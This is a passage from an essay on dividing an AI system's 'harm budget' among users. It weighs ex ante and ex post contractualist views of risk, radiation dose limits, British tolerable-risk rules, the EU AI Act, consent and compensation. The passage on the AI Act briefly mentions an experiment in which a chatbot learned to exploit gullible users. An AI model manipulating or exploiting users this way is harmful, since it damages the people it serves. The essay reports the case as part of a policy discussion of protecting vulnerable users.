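Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will die, and we can either remove that risk or save 100 Texans from certain death. The expected number of deaths is 800 in New York and 100 in Texas. The usual ex ante and ex post views both favour the Texans, because each New Yorker's risk is tiny and probably nobody in New York will die.

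Francis argues for the New Yorkers in two steps. First, suppose a lottery is certain to kill 800 of the eight million, and we can save either those 800 or one man, Ted, who will otherwise certainly die. Surely we should save the 800, so each New Yorker's 1 in 10,000 risk must count for something against certain death. Second, the strength of one person's claim can't depend on how many others have similar claims, or on whether they would all die together. So the same risk must still count when either all the New Yorkers will die or none will.

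In the resulting theory, whether a claim is serious enough to count against a stronger one depends on the worst harm the person might suffer, however unlikely that harm is. The claim's weight in the total and its power to exclude weaker claims depend on the expected harm. A small risk of death therefore counts against certain death, but we may still prevent millions of broken fingers instead of removing one person's small risk of death.

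Joe Horton objects that views of this kind never let migraines outweigh the death of a known person, but do let enough migraines outweigh the death of one Californian chosen at random. Francis accepts this result and compares it to making in-flight entertainment systems. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, air pollution from making them kills roughly 100 to 330 people a year, yet few people think these deaths make it wrong to manufacture them. It would seem much worse if production released a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy. Many people's intuitions distinguish between the two cases, but those intuitions could be wrong, and the death toll is a very rough estimate.

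### Combining the two kinds of complaint

Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, lets people object to both the harm they suffered and the risk they faced. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still object to the risk. If it fires, Smith can object to both the risk and the harm.

With vaccine 1, each child can object to having a paralysed leg and to having faced a 100 percent chance of it. A child who dies from vaccine 2's failure can object to dying and to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. Suikkanen argues that the first pair of complaints is stronger if risk counts heavily enough. On the scale used for Ann, a paralysed leg costs 2 points and death costs 10. If each point of expected loss has weight *w*, vaccine 2 is better when

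2 + 2*w* > 10 + 0.01*w*, which means *w* > 4.02

Facing the prospect of a harm would then have to count about four times as much as suffering it. Suikkanen does not give a weight, and points out that some version of the theory can match any plausible set of verdicts about such cases. This protects the theory from counterexamples but makes it less informative, because we have to know the right verdicts before we can choose the weight.

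Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, defends a limited priority for identified victims within the ex post view. In the paper's example, we must either fire a revolver once at a person, with one bullet in six chambers, or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. Both options have the same expected number of deaths, but Zameska argues that we should destroy the box. If the box is empty, firing the revolver endangers a real person for the sake of nobody, which we can't justify to that person.

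One could object that the two cases are more alike than this suggests, because the revolver has no victim either if the chamber is empty. Zameska would reply that the person in front of the gun exists whether or not the chamber is loaded, and is owed a justification. The argument also seems to favour destroying the box when there is a one in six chance that it contains 100 people. Zameska regards this as a general problem for theories that do not add up complaints.

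This gives a developer a reason to put current users before people who may never use the system. But it doesn't favour a current user whose risk the developer knows over other current users, since all of them certainly exist.

### Complaints under the four policies

What these views imply about policies A to D depends on the alternative. Suppose each harm is a death, counted as a loss of 10 points, and a more cautious version of the system would prevent all the deaths but be less useful, so that each of the million users would lose 0.02 points. The expected loss from the deaths is 1,000 points a year and the loss from caution would be 20,000, so anyone who counts only the total would keep whichever policy is in force.

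| Policy | Largest expected loss for any user, ex ante | Verdict | Expected loss of whoever is worst off, ex post | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | Permitted | About 10 | Forbidden |
| B | 0.1 | Forbidden | About 10 | Forbidden |
| C | 0.001 | Permitted | 0.01 | Permitted |
| D | 10 | Forbidden | 10 | Forbidden |

On the ex ante view, A is in every user's interest, because a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is less bad for each of them than the loss of usefulness. But A is worse on the ex post view, because somebody is almost certain to die under it and no other user loses nearly as much from the cautious version.

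The ex post figures discount the worst-off user's loss by the chance that nobody dies. This makes C look best, even though it could kill 100,000 people at once. Without the discount, the ex post view would forbid C too. The ex ante view treats C the same as A, so neither view reflects the aversion to catastrophe that many people feel.

The verdict on B assumes that the developer can tell which users are exposed. If it can't, everyone's apparent risk is 1 in 10,000, and Frick's view permits B. Steuwer's does not, because the exposed users' actual risk is 1 in 100. On Francis's view, D is forbidden because a loss of 0.02 points is trivial beside certain death. But B may be permitted, because 0.02 is a fifth of the exposed users' expected loss of 0.1 points. If a fifth is enough to count, the losses of the other 990,000 users together outweigh the risk to the 10,000.

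For Steuwer, A also depends on how the system fails. If a chatbot occasionally gives a dangerous answer at random, its victims are harmed by bad luck. But if it always gives the wrong dose to people with a rare gene, those people are certain to be harmed, and the policy is really D, except that the victims haven't been identified.

### When better prediction identifies the victims

Systems that profile their users can supply those names. Suppose a company runs a chatbot that kills 100 of its million users a year, and nobody can tell who is at risk. On Frick's view, the company may keep it running, as with policy A. The company then analyses users' conversations and finds that all the deaths occur among 10,000 users. The expected loss for each of these users rises from 0.001 points to 0.1, which is more than the 0.02 points lost through caution. Running the chatbot is now impermissible, even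 though the chatbot itself hasn't changed. With these numbers, it becomes impermissible as soon as the company can identify anyone whose risk is much above 1 in 500.

This seems to reward ignorance, because a company could keep its product permissible by never looking at who comes to harm. Frick can reply that ignorance is an excuse only when finding out would be more burdensome than we can reasonably expect. A company that already stores the relevant conversations could hardly claim that it would be. But if the obstacle is users' privacy, the reply depends on how much privacy people should give up for better predictions.

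Defenders of the ex ante view can also point out that the new information lets the company give the cautious version to the 10,000 people at risk and leave everyone else's unchanged. On this view, the original deployment becomes wrong because a better one is now available, not because the victims' names matter in themselves. This is a good answer, but only if the company can treat users differently.

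On the ex post view, learning who will die changes nobody's complaint, so there is no advantage in remaining ignorant. But this view also implies that the company should have switched to the cautious version from the start, and the same would apply to many other useful products with a very small risk of death.

Rüger illustrates a related problem with a choice between two vaccines, each of which will fail a different group of 1,000 unknown children. After choosing one, we learn which children it will fail. Rüger argues that learning this gives us no reason to switch, because 1,000 other children would die instead. A company could face the same choice between two versions of a chatbot. On Frick's view, it should replace the version whose victims it has identified with one that kills just as many unidentified people, so users could become victims simply because the company knows less about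 them.

Steuwer's view avoids this. If a user's medical condition means the chatbot will certainly harm them, profiling only reveals a complaint they already had. If the harm is truly random, no profile could identify the victims beforehand. But in practice, a company often won't know which case it faces, and any estimate of individual risk depends on the information used to make it. Better data could still change the company's decision by showing that apparently random failures have a fixed cause.

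Francis proposes that each person's claim should match their own assessment of their risk, but only when the decision-maker and everyone affected have the same information. Profiling breaks that condition because the company may know that a user is in danger when the user does not. A user may also know about an allergy they have never mentioned to the company. Francis leaves such cases open. The company could reduce the difference in information by telling the 10,000 users what it has found, which would also let them decide whether to keep using the chatbot.

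## How a harm budget could be divided

Regulators of radiation and industrial accidents have had to divide risk between people for decades. Several limit both the total harm and the share any one person may bear, so their rules are a useful starting point for dividing an AI system's harm budget.

### Radiation limits

Radiation regulators usually assume that a person's extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. The expected number of cancers then depends only on the collective dose, which is the sum of everyone's doses. A thousand people who each receive 1 millisievert (mSv) have the same collective dose as ten people who each receive 100 mSv.

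The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which recommends dose limits to governments, treats these two cases differently even though their totals are the same. ICRPaedia's *Principle of optimisation* (2019), an entry in the commission's online encyclopedia, calls for keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable and also for restricting individual doses to avoid inequities. Slides by CEPN, a French radiation protection centre, trace the idea of restricting individual doses to the commission's Publication 26.

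*Revisiting Tolerability and Reasonableness in the System of Radiological Protection* (Homma, Le Guen and colleagues, 2026) treats tolerability and reasonableness as two separate tests. A dose must be tolerable for the person who receives it and as low as reasonably achievable. The chapter *System of Radiation Protection* in the EU's radiation directive makes both legal requirements.

ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* gives the commission's current figures:

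| Part of the body | Workers, per year | Public, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 20 mSv on average over five years, and at most 50 mSv in any one year | 1 mSv |
| Lens of the eye | 20 mSv on average over five years, and at most 50 mSv in any one year | 15 mSv |
| Skin | 500 mSv | 50 mSv |

The whole-body limits are meant to avoid an intolerable risk of effects that occur by chance, such as cancer. The limits for skin and eyes prevent direct damage to tissue. Workers may receive 20 times as much radiation as the public, but once a worker declares that she is pregnant, the embryo should receive no more than about 1 mSv over the rest of the pregnancy.

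Dose limits do not apply to patients, because a limit could prevent a scan or a treatment that would do them more good than harm. The commission also allows higher doses for informed volunteers in urgent rescues and for informed people who look after patients treated with radioactive substances. These exceptions cover people who benefit from the exposure themselves or have agreed to it.

Regulators check the public dose limit using a "representative person" rather than the average person. In the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Radiation Protection of the Public and the Environment*, this person's dose is typical of the more highly exposed people. An AI developer could similarly test a chatbot on the conversations of its heaviest users. But two people with the same exposure may not be equally vulnerable, so the developer would also have to test it on the users whom a bad answer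 would hurt most.

A regulator can also keep the individual limit and drop the duty to go below it. McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed this in July 2026. Nuclear plants, hospitals and others would have to take stricter measures as workers' doses approached the limit, but would no longer have to keep all doses as low as reasonably achievable. The commission's chairman said that this removed ambiguity without changing the standard. In late August, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* that the change was still pending.

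Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people who live near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses. Suppose a million people each receive 0.01 mSv a year. If all their doses rose to 1 mSv, everyone would still be within the public limit, but the collective dose would be 100 times as high. Operators might not let doses rise that far, and the commission says its limits are well below the levels linked to health effects. But an AI rule that capped only each user's risk would likewise let total expected harm rise while every user stayed under the cap.

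### Tolerable risk in Britain

In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which describes three criteria that regulators use. An equity criterion gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, usually by setting a maximum risk for any individual. A utility criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with its benefit, and a technology criterion requires the best available controls.

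HSE finds fault with each of them when regulators use it alone. The equity criterion can lead them to plan for unrealistic worst cases at disproportionate cost, while the utility criterion puts no upper limit on anyone's risk. The technology criterion could force a furniture factory to be as clean as a medicine factory. HSE therefore combines all three:

| Individual risk of death per year | HSE's judgment |
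|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

These numbers are guidelines, not rigid rules. A worker who faced a 1 in 1,000 risk every year for 40 years would have about a 4 percent chance of dying from it. Few workers face a risk that high. In 1999/2000, the annual death rate was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 389,000 in services. HSE says that its upper limits "rarely bite", because risks that high usually cause public concern first.

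Domestic gas is an example of concentrated harm. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year, which is below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. But some landlords skipped simple safety checks, so their tenants, who were often young, faced a higher risk. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity. A numerical limit might not have prompted it to act, because even if 1 percent of the population had borne all the risk, their yearly risk would have been about 1 in 15,000, still within the public limit.

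HSE also has a separate limit for disasters at major industrial sites. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. With this limit, HSE's framework can distinguish between policies that the pooled measures could not. Suppose the harms in policies A to D were deaths, and HSE's limits applied to them:

| Policy | Highest individual risk | Within the public limit? | Within the disaster limit? |
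|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | Just | Yes |
| B | 1 in 100 | No | Yes |
| C | 1 in 10,000 | Just | No |
| D | Certain | No | Yes, if the deaths are separate events |

Only Policy A passes both tests, and its developer would still have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. Policy C fails because it has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people.

For risks in the middle range, operators must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for chemical sites and since withdrawn, made this test stricter as individual risk rose. It valued preventing one expected death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. Near the bottom of the middle range, an operator might have had to spend that much and no more. Near the individual limit, the guidance mentioned a possible factor of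 10, which would mean spending £16.5 million for the same reduction in expected deaths. Inspectors could raise the factor if children, elderly people or hospital patients were nearby, because these groups are harder to evacuate and may be more vulnerable.

### Legal duties towards particular groups

Laws on AI and driverless cars rarely set numbers like these. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025. It covers effects as well as intentions, so a company could break it with a chatbot that learned to exploit people, even if the company never intended that. But gullibility isn't a listed vulnerability, so the law might not protect all the users the chatbot exploited in the experiment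 by Williams and colleagues.

The Act also sets duties, with later starting dates, for systems it classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring and policing. Providers must consider whether a system is likely to adversely affect people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. They must also ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. However, the Act sets no maximum risk for any group, and a general-purpose chatbot isn't automatically high-risk.

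In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended that driverless cars put no category of road user, such as cyclists or pedestrians, at higher risk than conventional driving does. Judging by Waymo's figures, its cars would meet this standard for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but nobody has published the data needed to apply it to children near school buses.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer as a whole. Because both standards concern overall safety, a vehicle could meet them while increasing the risk to a small group, unless the detailed principles prevent it.

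### Dividing ten units of effort

Suppose an AI system has 990,000 ordinary users and 10,000 vulnerable ones. The developer expects 49.5 harms a year among the ordinary users (a risk of 1 in 20,000 each) and 100 among the vulnerable users (1 in 100 each). The developer has ten more units of safety effort to allocate, and each unit can prevent either 4 harms to ordinary users or 3 to vulnerable users.

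| Rule | Units spent on vulnerable users | Harms to ordinary users | Harms to vulnerable users | Total | Risk to each vulnerable user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further effort | 0 | 49.5 | 100 | 149.5 | 10 in 1,000 |
| Least total harm | 0 | 9.5 | 100 | 109.5 | 10 in 1,000 |
| Ceiling of 8 in 1,000, then least total | 6.7 | 36.2 | 80 | 116.2 | 8 in 1,000 |
| Harm to vulnerable users counts 1.5 times | 10 | 49.5 | 70 | 119.5 | 7 in 1,000 |
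| Maximin | 10 | 49.5 | 70 | 119.5 | 7 in 1,000 |
| Equal risk | 10 | 6,930 | 70 | 7,000 | 7 in 1,000 |

To minimise the total, the developer spends everything on ordinary users, because that averts 4 harms rather than 3. Utilitarians and many economists would defend this. Bognar (2024) defends cost-benefit analysis, which adds up harms and benefits in money, in *Trading Off Lives and Livelihoods*. For example, if workers accept an extra $900 a year for an additional 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the analysis values one expected death at $9 million. The main objection is that all the effort goes to people who are already fairly safe. Their risk falls from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 104,000, while people with a risk of 1 in 100 get nothing. But this rule needs the least data, because the developer only has to know how many harms each measure averts, not who would have suffered them.

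Equal risk would be a terrible rule here, although it appeals to people who think that everyone has a right to the same protection. Even with all ten units, the developer can't reduce vulnerable users' risk below 7 in 1,000, so it could make the risks equal only by levelling down, which would mean harming about 6,880 more ordinary users. A developer could instead treat equality as one aim among several but, as with the false face matches, would have to choose between measuring the gap and the ratio. Under the ceiling of 8 in 1,000, the gap shrinks while the ratio rises from 200 to 219. To apply any of these measures, the developer needs an accurate risk estimate for every group, including the safest.

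Maximin makes the worst-off group as safe as possible, which is also the aim of much robust training. Followers of Rawls would support it, and so would contractualists who compare people's complaints ex ante, since the vulnerable users have the strongest complaint. Compared with minimising the total, it spares 30 vulnerable users and leaves 40 more ordinary users to be harmed. This trade may seem reasonable, but maximin would also accept far worse ones. If each unit averted only 0.1 harms to vulnerable users, maximin would still give them all ten units and avert one harm instead of 40. Bognar similarly objects that contractualism can disregard substantial harms to many people to spare a few people slightly greater ones.

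Maximin also depends heavily on identifying the worst-off group. If 10,000 vulnerable users suffered 100 harms a year, a fall to 70 would probably be visible in the yearly counts, provided the developer recorded which users were harmed. A group of 100 people with the same initial risk per person would average only one harm a year. The developer could easily overlook that group, or mistake a safer group that had an unlucky year for the worst-off.

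With an individual ceiling, the developer first brings everyone below a fixed risk, then minimises total harm. This is close to what the ICRP and HSE do. In the example, meeting the ceiling of 8 in 1,000 takes two thirds of the effort and results in 6.7 more harms than the lowest possible total. The weakness of this rule is that someone has to choose the ceiling, and a group just above it gets priority over a group just below it.

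A developer may also be unable to meet the ceiling. If the harms were deaths, HSE's public limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow only one a year among the 10,000 vulnerable users. Meeting that limit would take 33 units, all spent on those users. A developer with ten units would have to find more money, withdraw the system from them or offer them a more restricted version. To apply a ceiling, the developer must also establish an upper bound on the risk to every group the ceiling covers, which takes many tests if the ceiling is low.

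A less rigid option is to count harm to vulnerable people more heavily. Prioritarians would do this for people who are badly off, and HSE's withdrawn guidance does something similar for people at high risk. Bognar mentions proposals to pay more to protect the vulnerable, without taking a position on them. In the example, all the effort switches to vulnerable users at a weight of 4/3. Choosing a weight of 1.4 instead of 1.3 therefore moves all the protection to them, and no measurement can show which weight is right. The switch would be more gradual if the first units of effort devoted to a group averted more harm than later ones.

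An overall budget limits all these choices. Each unit that the developer moves from ordinary to vulnerable users adds one harm to the total. If the budget were 115 harms a year, the developer could give vulnerable users at most 5.5 units, which would leave their risk at 8.35 in 1,000. Neither maximin nor the ceiling of 8 in 1,000 would fit within that budget. A strict limit on the total can therefore prevent a developer from protecting the people at greatest risk, so whoever sets the budget should set the total and the ceiling on individual risk together.

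### Risk in return for benefit

None of these calculations includes the benefits people get from the system. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that we may expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger each other, for example, but most of them benefit from being allowed to drive.

One simple version of this idea makes each person's risk proportional to their benefit. Under maximin, vulnerable users in the example face 140 times the risk of ordinary users, so they would have to gain 140 times as much from the system. Under the least-total rule, they would have to gain more than 1,000 times as much. Gains that large are implausible for most products, although a medical chatbot might come closer if its vulnerable users had no other access to a doctor.

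Strict proportionality, however, would let a developer expose the people who most need something to the greatest risk, because they gain the most from getting it. A patient in severe pain might accept a dangerous answer because nobody has offered a safer one. Hansson's requirement of a fair system is more demanding, because the developer must also consider whether the risk is necessary and whether others carry their share. The developer would need to know what each group gains from the AI system, which user ratings don't reliably show.

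The ICRP's exemption for patients follows a similar logic, but a doctor must justify the procedure and keep the dose no higher than its medical purpose requires. A chatbot that gives franker answers to people with chronic pain has no comparable safeguard unless the developer builds one.

### Consent

The ICRP also makes exceptions for informed volunteers. ICRPaedia cites human dignity and personal autonomy as the basis for its emphasis on informed choice. A similar exception for AI would let people accept more risk for themselves than a developer could impose on them.

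Suppose the developer tells the 10,000 vulnerable users about their 1 in 100 risk and offers them a cautious version with a risk of 1 in 1,000. If 6,000 accept, the expected number of harms is 6 among them and 40 among the other 4,000, for a total of 46 instead of 100. Those who keep the original version have at least chosen it. Libertarians would defend this rule, and so would anyone who thinks that a competent adult should decide which risks to take.

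But people can agree to a long list of terms without understanding the risk. Some of the people at greatest risk, such as children or people in a mental health crisis, may be unable to give meaningful consent, and others may have no good alternative. To tell people about their risk, the developer also has to identify them and know the risk fairly accurately.

Higher pay for dangerous work is weak evidence of the risks people would accept from an AI system. Bognar notes that economists use such wages to value risks of death between about 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. Someone who accepts $900 for a 1 in 10,000 risk would not necessarily accept $90,000 for a 1 in 100 risk, even though the pay and the risk are both a hundred times larger.

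### Compensation

A developer could also impose risks and compensate people for them. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses an Amish farmer called Jeb, who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people in his position each have a one in a million chance of being injured by plane debris, and Jeb loses an arm this way.

Those responsible could pay $500,000 to each injured person, which Endörfer assumes is enough to make up for the injury. Or they could pay everyone at risk 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. With ten expected injuries, both schemes cost $5 million on average. A risk-neutral person would also value them equally beforehand, so the ex ante view gives no reason to prefer the first. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb that he was owed nothing more than his 50 cents.

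Defenders of the ex ante view could reply that most people dislike risk and would choose the insurance. Endörfer answers that even cautious people would give it up for a larger advance payment, perhaps $10,000, and that Jeb would still have far too little. Defenders could also reply that we have a general duty to help injured people. If that duty covers only emergency treatment, Jeb remains much worse off than he could have been. If it is as generous as full compensation, the ex post view can permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses one of its main advantages.

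Compensation therefore makes the ex post view much less restrictive. If a payment leaves an injured person no worse off than they would otherwise have been, they no longer have a strong complaint against the activity. But this works only for harms that money can make up for, and no payment can compensate a person who dies.

In the example with ten units of effort, requiring the developer to pay $500,000 for every harm wouldn't change how it divides its effort. The developer would save $2 million with each unit devoted to ordinary users and $1.5 million with each unit devoted to vulnerable ones, so it would still choose the division with the least total harm. Vulnerable users would suffer the same 100 harms and receive $50 million in compensation. To protect them beforehand, a regulator would need to set higher payments for harm to vulnerable users or cap their risk.

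A compensation scheme also has to establish whom the system harmed. Suppose 5 percent of 10,000 vulnerable users would have a mental health crisis in any case, and a chatbot raises this to 6 percent. The chatbot caused 100 of the 600 crises, but there may be no way to tell which ones. The company could pay all 600 people in full, at six times the cost of paying only those it harmed, or give each of them a sixth of the amount, which would leave the real victims with too little.

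### People who never use the system

Jeb bears a risk from air travel without benefiting from it. Many people are in a similar position with AI systems, such as a pedestrian near a driverless taxi or someone police suspect after a false face match. They have not agreed to any terms of use and can't protect themselves by leaving the service.

The stricter public limits in radiation and workplace safety protect people in this position. HSE applies its public limit to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society".

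Leaving non-users out of a harm budget can make a worse policy look better. Suppose that in the earlier example, the developer also expects 20 harms a year to non-users, and each unit of effort spent on them would avert 5. A developer who counts only users spends nothing on non-users and reports a total of 109.5 harms, although the true total is 129.5. A developer who counts everyone spends four units on non-users, which averts all 20 of those harms, and six on ordinary users. The true total falls to 125.5, but all the remaining harms are to users, so anyone who looked only at users would think this developer had done worse.

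The obstacle is measuring harm to people who don't use the system. A chatbot company can count its users, but it doesn't know how many people receive threatening letters written with its chatbot. Waymo can include pedestrians in its harm figures because crashes leave records. Developers of other systems would need complaints, police reports or surveys of non-users.

A ceiling on harm to non-users should account for what the system replaces. If a driverless taxi injures fewer pedestrians than the human drivers it replaces, banning it would put pedestrians at greater risk, even though they never chose to share the road with it. The expert group's comparison with conventional driving allows for this. Such a comparison would be harder to make for a chatbot, which often does things that nobody did before.

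### Who should set the budget

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems make many of the judgments about acceptable risk themselves. They know their systems best, but they may also profit from allowing more harm. Police forces had a similar conflict of interest when they lobbied for face recognition settings that produced more suspects but also more false matches.

HSE's limit for industrial disasters came from a more public process. Reports on the chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, went before Parliament, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. HSE then used that judgment as a guide for other sites. The limit therefore reflects a political decision about one place, and HSE warns that it may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

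Britain is reconsidering who should make such decisions for nuclear power. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, led a taskforce on reforming nuclear regulation, which recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In March 2026, Shanks (2026), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, accepted on the government's behalf that the current system was slow and overly cautious. The government also plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in law and has asked an expert panel to examine how the nuclear industry applies HSE's framework, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*.

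Elected governments have more authority than companies to decide who should bear a risk, but they also have other aims. The American proposal on radiation followed an order from President Trump to reform the nuclear regulator, while his administration wanted to quadruple nuclear energy production. An independent regulator could better resist such pressure, though voters would have less say.

A public body also has the practical advantage that it can add up risks across companies, while no single developer can see the total. The ICRP's limits apply to a person's total dose from all regulated sources in the same category, such as public exposure. If someone uses five AI systems and each adds a 1 in 10,000 risk, the combined risk is about 5 in 10,000, even if every developer stays within its own ceiling.

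The people at risk could also take part in the decision, as the ICRP recommends, but a simple vote wouldn't protect a small group. In the example, ordinary users make up 99 percent of voters, and each is safest if the developer spends all ten units on their group. Hiding from voters which group they belong to wouldn't help, because each would then want the lowest average risk. Either way, self-interested voters would choose the least-total rule and leave vulnerable users with a risk of 1 in 100.

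Voters aren't always so self-interested. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, British regulators consulted the public about licensing companies that run adventure activities for children. The past risk of death was low, and regulators normally reserved licences for dangers such as explosives and nuclear plants. The public wanted licensing anyway, and it became law in 1996.
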